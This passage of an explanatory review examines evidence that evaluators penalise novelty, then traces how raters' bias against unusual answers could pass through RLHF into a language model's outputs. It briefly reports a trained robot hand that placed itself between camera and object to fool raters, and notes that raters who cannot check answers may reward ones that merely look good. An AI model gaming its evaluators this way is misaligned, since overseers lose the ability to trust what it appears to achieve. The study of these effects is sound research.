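One panel member reported feeling "more negative about things that are too far from what we do", and asked why the firm should research something it could never implement. That is a sensible reason for a company to turn down a project, but the researchers can't distinguish it from a dislike of novelty, because they measure novelty as distance from what the firm already does. They also couldn't observe how the projects turned out, so they don't claim that the panels chose badly.

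Criscuolo and colleagues expected busy panels to fall back on familiar projects and report that they did, but the pattern in their coefficients seems less clear. When a panel's workload was one standard deviation above average, projects at the 25th and 90th percentiles of novelty each lost about 24 points, while a project near the peak lost about 18. A heavy workload thus seems to have hurt moderately ordinary projects as much as moderately novel ones, and only extremely novel projects much more.

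A second test gives the researchers better support. They knew the order in which one panel discussed the 267 applications it judged. Novel projects had an advantage early in a meeting, but it shrank with each application discussed and would have disappeared after about 50. This fits the idea that tired judges avoid novelty, but the same pattern could appear if the panel tended to leave awkward applications until last.

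### Journals and grant renewals

At 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even among those whose reviewers were about equally enthusiastic. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of journals in a manuscript's reference list were.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2021, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers at the top journal in the data neither favoured nor penalised novelty. The editors, who make the final decision, strongly favoured it, even among manuscripts of similar quality. Some manuscripts were reviewed at two journals, and the two sets of editors responded differently to the novelty of the same work. The preference therefore seems to come at least partly from the editors rather than from some hidden strength of novel manuscripts.

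The novelty that journals favour may be fairly tame. According to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), the findings suggest that journals favour novel research that is "well situated in the existing literature". A reference list can reveal only an unusual mix of known sources, so a manuscript that ignored earlier work altogether might not register as novel.

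The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, lets scientists compete to renew a grant when it runs out. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, analysed 103,164 periods of funding between 1980 and 2015. They argue that novelty and risk differ, since a new idea may be easy to test, so they measured the two separately. They found that grants with more novel research were renewed more often.

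Riskier grants were renewed less often by all four measures of risk. The renewal rate for the riskiest tenth of grants was 9.5 percentage points lower than for the safest tenth when risk was measured by the gap between a grant's most and least cited papers. It was 11.1 points lower when risk was measured by how far later scientists cited those papers while ignoring the older work they built on. The other two measures counted keyword pairs. The difference was 6.9 points for pairs that were new to the scientist's own research, and 4.0 points for pairs that nobody else funded through the same NIH committee was using.

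Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty for risky grants is probably too large. It was steeper in novel areas of research, where funders have the least reason to be sure that a risky project will fail, and risky grants that won renewal later produced papers that patents cited more often. But the patent evidence covers only renewed grants, and their average success can't show how the grants that narrowly missed renewal would have done. The researchers also inferred a grant's risk from the papers it had already produced, so a committee may have been reacting to a weak paper among them.

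### Why the results differ

The table shows what each group of researchers compared the work with.

| What the evaluators judged | What counted as new | Outcome for the most novel or unusual work |
|---|---|---|
| Short grant proposals at a medical school | Keyword pairs absent from the medical literature | Lower scores |
| Applications for a firm's research money | Keyword pairs absent from the employees' listed skills | Less money than for intermediate novelty |
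| Manuscripts at 49 journals | Journals that papers seldom cite together | Accepted more often |
| NIH grants due for renewal | Keyword pairs that no other scientist funded through the same committee was using | Renewed less often |

Azoulay and Greenblatt call the last of these measures "standing out" and treat it as a form of risk. The calculation is nearly the same as for the medical school study's measure of novelty, but the comparison group is different. Azoulay and Greenblatt's own measure of novelty gave the opposite result. So whether evaluators appear to penalise novelty can depend on whose earlier work the researcher compares a project with.

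Authors also decide what to submit, and where. Entering the medical school's competition took a few pages of text, so people could easily submit a speculative idea. Journal manuscripts usually report research that is already funded and finished. If a scientist tries ten unusual projects and three work, a journal's editors may see only those three, so they can favour novelty without seeing the seven that failed.

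Selection also makes published papers a poor guide to how journals treat novelty. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes work by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan on the reception of novel papers. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an Impact Factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) 18 per cent lower than that of comparable papers, according to the website Social Science Space. This could mean that leading journals rejected the novel papers, or that researchers expected rejection and never submitted them there. Teplitskiy and colleagues had records of both rejected and accepted manuscripts, which makes their evidence on editors' decisions stronger, although they couldn't observe papers that researchers sent elsewhere.

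Funders also take more risk than journals, because they pay before anyone knows whether a project will work. In the 2021 analysis, novel submissions were not much riskier than others, judging by their later citations, so editors had little reason to be wary of them. But risk can't be the whole explanation. The medical school's evaluators had none of their own money at stake and were asked about impact, yet they gave the most novel proposals lower scores. The NIH does lose money when projects fail, yet it renewed novel grants more often.

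### How the laboratory mechanisms fare

None of these four studies measured how uncertain the evaluators felt, so none can test Mueller and colleagues' theory directly. The medical school competition comes closest, because random assignment gave some evaluators proposals they knew little about. Those evaluators should have been less sure of their judgement, and they gave higher scores. But people who know little about a subject don't always feel uncertain. A heart specialist, for example, may miss the problems in a thyroid proposal and score it with confidence.

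A narrower prediction is that evaluators who know less about the topic should penalize novelty more. The researchers' own explanation for the penalty, that experts misread ideas outside the established way of thinking, might suggest the opposite. They found no reliable difference in either direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. Scores for novel proposals were also no more spread out than scores for the others, so these scientific reviewers, like those at the journals, didn't disagree more about novel work.

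Rietzschel's students chose less original ideas partly because they expected original ones to be less feasible. Doubts about feasibility seem to explain less of the bias among the scientists who judged the medical school competition. In an earlier analysis of that competition, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Only a minority of that penalty could come from doubts about feasibility.

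In the laboratory, people with the power to decide tended to be harder on novel or unpopular ideas, and the circus managers in Berg's study undervalued strong new acts. The editors at the top journal had the final say and favoured novelty more than their reviewers did, so authority and a liking for novelty can go together. Editors may differ from other managers because readers and rival journals reward them for publishing something new. They weren't assigned the role at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of authority from the effect of the kind of person who becomes an editor.

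Of the four settings, only the engineering firm has evidence on attention. Its panel became less favourable to novel projects as a meeting went on, whereas Blair and Mumford's students no longer clearly avoided original proposals when they had a time limit. A deadline and a long meeting strain people in different ways, and the student result was weak.

Two other mechanisms remain untested among professionals. The first is failure to recognize novelty. The researchers calculated novelty from keywords and references, and the medical school's evaluators were asked only about impact, so the evaluators may have seen that a proposal was new and still expected little from it. The second is misforecasting, which is untested because a rejected grant proposal or company project usually leaves no result to compare with the forecast.

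## How raters' judgements of unusual answers would pass into a trained model

When a rater turns down an unusual answer, her choice also affects later answers, because developers use it to change how often a language model produces answers of that kind. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually train a language model to follow instructions first, then fit a reward model to raters' preferences, and finally adjust the language model to score higher on the reward model.

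### From comparisons to scores

A rater usually sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better one. Some developers let her say how strongly she prefers it, on a five- or eight-point scale, but they commonly record only which answer won. Suppose four raters in ten think an unusual answer is brilliant, and the other six slightly prefer an ordinary one. The training data will show only that the ordinary answer won 60 per cent of the time.

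To turn these choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, raters choose A half the time. If A leads by 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by 2, 88 per cent.

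The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a single score instead of text. For each comparison, they adjust it to reduce −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer), which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The model later scores many answers that no rater has seen, using only features they share with the rated ones. If raters regularly mark down unfamiliar answers, the model may give low scores to unfamiliar answers in general.

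### From scores to a changed model

If developers simply trained for the highest score, the language model would end up giving only the top-scoring answer to each prompt. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this would happen even if raters preferred that answer by only 51 per cent to 49. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

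average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(new probability / starting probability) over the new model's answers. The developer chooses β, and a smaller β makes it cheaper to depart from the starting model. For each prompt, the optimum is

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

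where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To derive this, Lambert rewrites the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the right-hand side of the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best new model is the one that matches the right-hand side.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and developers often stop early. Many skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method has the same optimum, so it can also pass the raters' tendencies into the model.

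### An invented example

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in an ordinary or an unusual way, and initially gives the unusual answer 10 per cent of the time. The unusual answer is better by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but raters deduct 0.8 because it is unfamiliar. Its net score is 0.3 below the ordinary answer's, so raters prefer the unusual answer 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 43 per cent of the time. Without the deduction, they would prefer it 62 per cent of the time.

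With β = 0.1, the ratio of exp(reward/β) for the unusual answer to that for the ordinary one is e^(−3), or about 0.05. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio leaves the unusual answer at about 0.6 per cent of outputs. If the ratings had been unbiased, the ratio would have been e^5, or about 148, and the unusual answer would have reached about 94 per cent.

| β | Unusual answer's final share, with the deduction | Final share, without it |
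|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 94% |

So a modest difference in raters' choices, 43 per cent against 62, can become a very large difference in outputs. The size of that difference depends on β, which has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores. Training also amplifies the preferences of unbiased raters. In the last column, it nearly eliminates an ordinary answer that 38 per cent of them prefer.

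The deduction of 0.8 is invented, and probably too large. Of the psychology experiments, Blair and Mumford's is the closest to a rater's task, because participants chose between pairs of charity proposals. The gap they found, 40 per cent for original proposals against an average of 48, is a deduction of about 0.33 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With that deduction, an unusual answer that was better by 0.5 would still win most comparisons, but with β = 0.1 it would make up a little under 40 per cent of the trained model's outputs instead of 94.

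Random mistakes do much less harm. If a fifth of otherwise unbiased raters clicked at random, the unusual answer would win about 60 per cent of comparisons instead of 62, and after training would still make up about 85 per cent of outputs. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue more generally that independent errors tend to average out as the data grow, while a shift shared by many raters does not. They focus on stress and other temporary states, and propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measurements of raters.

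Repeated training can compound the effect. Developers sometimes train in rounds, starting each round from the model produced by the last. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with the same rewards have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. After two rounds, the 0.6 per cent share would fall to about 0.03 per cent. In the paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds led to better answers by the true standard than a smaller β did, so the two are not equivalent in practice.

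### Where the two-answer example misleads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study how a different bias, the preference for answers that agree with the user, passes from raters to a model by the same route. They prove that training makes a type of answer more common when that type is overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that raters penalise novelty.

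Their analysis also shows why average scores can mislead. Suppose nine in ten unusual answers score 0.5 below the ordinary ones, and one in ten scores 0.5 above. Unusual answers score 0.4 lower on average. With β = 1, their combined share falls from 10 to about 7 per cent. With stronger training, at β = 0.1, it rises to about 62 per cent, almost entirely because of the higher-scoring tenth. Strong training could therefore favour unusual answers that raters dislike on average, as long as the raters recognize the best ones.

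Unusual answers also face a disadvantage unrelated to raters. The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that rises with its score, so an answer that starts at 1 per cent needs a much higher score to become common than one that starts at 50 per cent, and an answer that starts at zero stays there. Xiao and colleagues show that this distorts the result even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. For direct preference optimisation, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that the implied reward is poorly calibrated for answers with a small starting probability, so the formula for the optimum is least reliable for the rarest answers.

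An answer that a model rarely gives may still be familiar to the rater. For example, a model might seldom recommend a local bus company that every rater in the town has used. The psychology experiments give no reason to expect raters to mark that answer down.

### How raters differ from the experiments' participants

Raters mostly judge text. A poem or joke is itself the finished product, as a circus act was for Berg's forecasters. A written business plan or repair method only describes something that may or may not work, which makes it more like the ideas in most of the laboratory experiments.

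Raters also don't invest in what they choose. A rater who prefers an unusual marketing plan won't have to carry it out, so she has less reason than a manager to fear its failure. But companies that supply ratings may test and monitor their raters, and if her supervisor checks her choices against other people's, she may pick the answer she expects them to pick.

Participants in the 2012 running-shoe study and the 2017 driverless-car study judged how creative an idea was. Developers rarely ask raters that, and more often ask which answer is better. The experiments in which students chose the best idea are therefore closer to what raters do than the better-known ones that used the implicit association test, though the choice experiments are older and never tested the effect of uncertainty.

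Some raters are language models. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for direct preference optimisation now contain judgements from strong models, although leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The experiments tested people, so they help predict how a language model would judge an unusual answer only if its training passed on people's tendencies.

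### Six predictions

The table gives the predictions that follow if raters behave like the participants did, with a judgement of how well the experiments support each.

| Prediction | Experiments behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual answers lose most when raters can't check them and must name one best answer | Lottery, essay and film clips | Moderate for creativity ratings, untested for choices |
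| Telling raters to value creativity may not help | The same three, and the choice of teaching ideas | Fair for general encouragement, poor for a specific instruction |
| Familiarity, or attempting the task first, shrinks the deduction | Mouse tracking with people's own ideas, and the ranking of new products | Weak for familiarity, mixed for attempting the task |
| Unusual answers split raters, so agreement filters remove them | Pitches, films, art and sandwiches | Good for the split, weak for its effect on filtering |
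| Practising peers forecast success better than supervisors | Circus acts | One strong field study, not replicated |
| Raters may favour unusual answers already shown to work | Mouse tracking with new products | Weak |

Raters often can't verify an answer, and Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. A forced choice between two answers also resembles the "one solution" condition of the essay experiment. Mueller and colleagues suspect that institutions create an aversion to creativity when they require people to identify the single "best" and most "accurate" idea. Raters would therefore probably mark down an unusual proof they can't follow more than an unusual limerick, and penalize unusual answers more if they must name one winner than if they can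 approve both.

The direction of the effect is less certain than it looks. Felt uncertainty didn't predict ratings in the essay experiment, and the medical school's evaluators were more generous about topics they knew less well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also warns that a rater who can't check an answer may reward one that only looks good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Because the raters saw only flat images, training taught the hand to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it. Raters could overrate an unusual answer that looks impressive for the same reason.

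The lottery and the film clips also made people uncertain or frightened about something other than the idea. A rater who doesn't know whether she will have work next week resembles those participants more closely than one who can't follow a proof. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that working conditions affect many raters at once, job insecurity could lead many of them to mark down unusual answers, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove that bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, though, that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and little from people who compare answers.

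**Instructions to value creativity.** Participants in the 2012 and 2017 experiments spoke well of creativity even when they were uncertain or frightened, so telling them to value it would have told them nothing new. Rietzschel's first experiment is more direct evidence that such instructions may not help, because telling students that a good idea is both original and feasible didn't improve their choices.

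But asking for the "most creative" ideas instead of the "best" did change what students chose, so an instruction can evidently work if it changes the question. Developers often give raters long, detailed guidelines, which could include a specific rule, such as preferring the less predictable of two equally accurate stories. A rule that just rewarded creativity would probably also lead raters to choose some worse answers, because people mostly rate novelty when asked about creativity.

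The mouse-tracking experiments suggest that brief familiarity would not remove the bias, because the pull towards ordinary uses persisted after a few repetitions. The pull was much weaker for people's own ideas, so a rater who first tries to write her own answer might be fairer to unusual ones. Berg's laboratory experiment on inventing products also suggests this.

Dennis's similar exercises made no reliable difference, however, and the benefit may extend only to answers like the rater's own. Someone who has just written a sonnet about grief may look more kindly on another odd sonnet, or she may compare everything with hers and mark down a prose poem. Developers could test this by having half their raters attempt each task first and checking whether the other half mark unusual answers lower. They would also have to allow for the extra time, because attempting a long answer takes far longer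 than comparing answers.

**Filters for agreement.** Suppose three raters compare each pair of answers and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. A pair that splits raters 50 to 50 will be kept 25 per cent of the time, while one that splits them 80 to 20 will be kept 52 per cent of the time. If unusual answers divide raters more, the filter will discard more of the comparisons that include them, and the reward model will have less evidence for scoring them.

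This effect is probably tiny at the size of disagreement that Johnson and Proudfoot measured. If one answer leads the other by one point on a 7-point scale, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, three raters all agree on about 35 per cent of such pairs. That falls to about 34 per cent if one answer's ratings are 7.28 per cent more spread out. Scientific reviewers didn't disagree more about novel work, so raters with similar training may not either.

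A filter that keeps only the comparisons on which raters agree does more damage when the raters all mark down unusual answers. In the invented example, the unusual answer wins 43 per cent of all comparisons, but only 29 per cent of those on which three raters agree. The score gap triples, from −0.3 to −0.9, and further training on that gap would make the answer rarer still. Filters exaggerate every majority preference, including good ones. A strict filter would also discard a lot of data, since Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 and 37 per cent from two projects with trained raters. Lambert leaves open whether developers should treat disagreement as noise or as information.

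A rater who regularly produces the kind of work she judges, such as a working comedian who compares jokes, is most like the circus performers in Berg's study. A supervisor who writes guidelines and audits other people's ratings is more like the circus managers. Berg's results predict that the comedian will be better than the supervisor at forecasting which jokes users like, especially when the jokes are novel. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier research in which expert judges who were creative themselves recognized creativity more accurately.

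Raters normally report their own preferences and don't forecast other people's. To use the comedian's advantage, a developer would have to ask her what share of users would like each joke, and could then check her forecasts against users' responses. It isn't clear that she would forecast better than ordinary users, since lay people forecast badly in the circus study but consumers did well in the Nuremberg one. Her popularity would be a poor reason to hire her, because Berg's performers forecast worst after undeserved success.

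**Unusual answers already shown to work.** Reis and his co-authors think innovative products attracted people's hands because someone had already made the idea work. A rater might likewise favour an unusual piece of code if she could see that it had passed its tests, or an unusual recipe if other cooks had reported good results. But the products' changing labels could also explain the result. Participants had also presumably heard of the products, whereas an answer shown to work can still be entirely new to the rater.

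Developers could easily test this by showing raters the same unusual answer with and without evidence that it works. The prediction matters least in mathematics and programming, where developers can check many answers automatically and reward correct ones without asking raters. It matters more for advice, plans and designs, which nobody can verify at the time of rating.

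## What has been measured when people rate unusual model outputs

Raters tend to choose the more typical of two answers, even when both are equally correct. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and measured it in several public sets of preference data. Their results are the best evidence that raters penalize unusual answers. There is much less evidence on when to expect a larger or smaller penalty, and some of it comes from research on other questions.

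### The more typical of two equally correct answers

Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions or please raters. A base model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the text before it. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer, so an answer made of expected words scores higher.

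Their main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score, then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. They also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness.

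| Pairs | Base model | Weight on typicality | How often an answer wins if it is one standard deviation more typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 59% |
| Equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 60% |
| All, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 64% |
| All, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 65% |

The last column follows from the published odds ratios. Zhang and colleagues report an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points for equally correct pairs, but that is the change from an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival to an answer one standard deviation more typical.

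A 59 or 60 per cent win rate for the more typical answer equals a deduction of 0.35 to 0.39 from the less typical one on the Bradley-Terry scale. The figure from Blair and Mumford's charity proposals was 0.33. The two results are close partly by chance, because the choice of one standard deviation as the unit is arbitrary, but both are well below the 0.8 in the previous section's invented example.

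The weights are smaller for all pairs than for the matched pairs, but the win rates are higher, because answers that differ in correctness also differ about twice as much in typicality as answers that don't. The matched pairs are the better test because unusual answers and wrong answers are evidently hard to separate.

Answers matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A correct answer can be muddled or incomplete, and muddled text is also harder to predict, so part of the apparent bias may be a reasonable dislike of bad writing. But matching would hide some of the bias if raters gave unfamiliar answers lower correctness scores than they deserved.

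Zhang and colleagues then sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and found that the preferred answer was also the more probable one under five base models in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. Sampling error is about two points either way, so the lowest figure is unlikely to be chance. But most of these datasets have no separate correctness scores, so the researchers couldn't match the answers in each pair on correctness, and raters who preferred correct answers would produce the same pattern. The rates were generally higher with larger base models, which have learned more facts, so their probabilities may follow correctness more closely.

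The datasets also differ in who did the rating, and only human ratings are evidence about people. People compared summaries in OpenAI's TL;DR dataset and scored answers in HelpSteer-v2. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and the Skywork data mix human and model ratings.

### From raters' tendency to a narrower model

Zhang and colleagues also worked out what such a bias would do in training. They assume that the reward equals an answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where α is the weight on typicality. The optimum is then

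new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

If all the answers are equally useful, training raises each probability to a power greater than 1. An exponent of 2, for example, turns a 90 to 10 split into about 99 to 1.

We can't use the measured weight directly in this formula, because the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the measurement used an average per token. With β = 0.1, a weight of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7, but for answers of 200 tokens the equivalent weight is 0.57/200, which gives an exponent of only 1.03. The bias could still have a large effect, because at this β a reward gap of 0.35 between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical one by about 33.

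The researchers also claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse, where a trained model keeps giving a few similar answers. For example, when asked for a joke about drinking, one of their models kept returning to a pun about scientists and atoms. They support the claim with the correlation in the preference data and the proof above, but they didn't compare a model trained on biased ratings with one trained on unbiased ratings. They also showed that asking a model for five answers with their probabilities makes its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. So unusual answers survive training, but this doesn't show whether raters are the reason a model seldom gives them.

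Other stages of training can make a model's writing more predictable before raters' preferences are used. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through their training. At each stage, the model wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, and the study used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising the stories were per token. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their stories were less surprising than the base models' stories, by 24.9 per cent for Zephyr and 9.2 per cent for OLMo-2. After training on preferences, the differences from the base models were 24.0 and 7.0 per cent, so that step did not make the stories any more predictable by this measure.

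Nik Khah and Bahreini also compared how predictable each story was to the family's fully trained model and to its base model. By this second measure, unlike the first, preference training did continue the change. Neither measure captures variety directly, since a model could write twenty predictable stories on twenty different subjects.

Training a model to imitate examples can leave its answers less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Preference training has reduced variety more consistently.

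### What a low probability misses

An answer with a low probability under a language model may be neither novel nor useful, since typing errors and wrong facts are improbable too. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that one of their least predictable stories was the single word "Silence". It scored 6.2 on their scale of surprise, where the average was about 2, because the first few tokens of any text are hard to predict and this story had no others. They solved the problem by scoring each story with its writing prompt in front.

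A follow-up experiment was less successful at separating unpredictability from poor quality. The methods that made Zephyr's stories less predictable also spoiled some of them, leaving too few good stories for a clean comparison. The paper also cites earlier work in which making a model choose its words more randomly was only weakly related to how novel people found the text, and more strongly related to how incoherent it was.

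Text can also be easy for a model to predict and still be new to the reader. The clearest sign of this is that reviewers rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals by human researchers.

### Raters who are unsure or under strain

The experiments of 2012 and 2017 suggest that raters will mark down unusual answers most when they feel uncertain, especially if they can't check the answers and must pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues' results don't test this, because HelpSteer's raters scored answers one at a time and nobody varied how certain they felt.

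The closest measurements are of how consistent raters are. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't reflect real preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions they didn't hold, or gave different answers when the wording changed. They also analysed two datasets of human ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

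Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is systematic, but some of the shift could come from careless clicking, because random answers on a bounded scale pull the average towards the middle. Suppose attentive raters give a harmless prompt an average of 20, and three raters in ten click at random, averaging 50. Removing the random clickers would lower the overall average from 29 to 20.

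These results are about harm, not unusual answers, but the researchers' argument suggests why unusual answers might be rated inconsistently. They say people often judge something new on the spot from whatever they notice first, so their verdict may change with the wording or the order of the options. They propose repeating items in a later session, rewording the question and randomising the order. Developers could use the same checks to test whether raters are less consistent about unusual answers than about ordinary ones.

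Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk address a rater's state more directly, but their proposal includes no measurements. They describe preference data as a mixture of judgements that people make in different states. Suppose rested raters choose the unusual answer 48 per cent of the time, strained raters choose it 40 per cent of the time, and strained raters supply a quarter of the judgements. Overall, raters will choose the unusual answer 46 per cent of the time, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions won't change that.

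They suggest that strain could affect the data in two ways. A rater may label violent or abusive material in the morning and compare ordinary answers in the afternoon, or the comparisons themselves may include distressing conversations. Either would be hard to detect from outside a company, because public datasets usually contain the prompts, answers and choices, and often the times, but don't reliably identify the rater and rarely record what she had been working on. The strain in question is also distress, whereas the 2012 lottery made people uncertain without distressing them.

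### The wording of the question and the effect of familiarity

Another prediction is that telling raters to value creativity may not help unless the instruction changes what they are judging. The most relevant measurements come from language models acting as raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked models at each stage of training to pick the "better" or the "more creative" of two stories, and first checked whether they could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked for the better story. When asked for the more creative one, both base models passed but all the trained models failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time.

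Scrambled text unsurprisingly looks novel, but no sensible person would call shuffled words the more creative story. Failures like these make it risky to have a small model rate creativity, whether or not human raters make similar mistakes. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related work in which models that reviewed scientific papers paid less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did.

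When the models were asked which story was better, training hardly changed their preference for predictable stories. No trained model's estimated preference grew by as much as one percentage point, though with only ten prompts, the data can't exclude growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. So there's little sign that these models acquired a typicality bias as raters, although their own writing had become more predictable. Training did make them more sensitive to the length and order of the stories.

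If familiarity matters, raters who know a kind of answer well should mark it down less. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), model judges assigned about twice the per-token probability to answers from their own model family as to answers from other families. They also favoured their own family's answers, and this preference shrank when the analysis took probability into account. The paper notes that the same cause might make an answer both easier to predict and better, so familiarity may not explain the preference.

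These comparisons can't show whether human raters would judge unusual answers more fairly after attempting the task themselves because, as far as Zhang and colleagues' analysis shows, the people in their datasets didn't write their own answers first. The evidence on this still comes from Berg's laboratory experiment and Dennis's less encouraging results.

### Raters who disagree

Most preference datasets have too few raters per answer to show how much opinions differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each answer and each pair of answers. Raters scored 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, from 1 to 5. Raters also compared ten pairs of answers per request and could mark a preference as strong or weak. The dataset contains 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons.

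People often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four models acting as judges. The language models' scores came from the probability they gave to each answer, so they measure how typical an answer is. All three kinds of score followed human ratings less closely where people disagreed or thought the answers were about equally good.

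Jiang and colleagues suspect that this happens because developers mostly train models on examples where raters agree. That is plausible, but part of the drop is arithmetic, because correlations fall when the things being compared are more alike. Suppose the quality of all the answers has a standard deviation of 0.6 and a reward model's errors have one of 0.8. The correlation between the model's scores and true quality is then 0.60. In a subset where quality varies half as much, the correlation is only 0.35, even though the model's errors are the same size. Answers that divide people also tend to have middling average ratings, so the same problem affects both comparisons. Reporting the size of the models' errors in each group would be more informative.

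The study doesn't show whether unusual answers cause more disagreement, because the researchers didn't measure novelty. They could get a first indication from their existing data by checking whether the 25 raters disagreed more on answers to which the language models assigned low probability. They could also draw three raters at random for each pair, keep only the pairs on which all three agreed, and count how many low-probability answers remained. This would test the prediction that filtering for agreement removes unusual answers.

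However, models may produce few unusual answers. In the same study, answers by different models to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them compared it to a river or a weaver.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Expert reviewers have also overrated novel ideas from a language model. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) built on an earlier study in which reviewers scored proposals for research on language models, some written by researchers and some by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a proposal to carry out. Of these proposals, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Another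 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished paper | Model's ideas, proposal | Model's ideas, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

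The proposal scores are hard to reconcile with a simple penalty for novelty, because reviewers gave the model's ideas higher scores than the human ones both for novelty and overall. But the reviewers were asked to score novelty, and researchers value it for its own sake, as the journal editors in Teplitskiy and colleagues' study did. Raters who compare travel plans or repair instructions may not have these reasons to reward it.

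The reviewers' main error was expecting too much of the model's ideas. They predicted an effectiveness score of 6.00 for these ideas, almost 1.9 points more than the finished papers received, while their predictions for the human ideas were nearly right on average. The drop from predicted to actual score was reliably larger for the model's ideas on all four scores. The finished papers based on the model's ideas also scored below those based on human ideas, but with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

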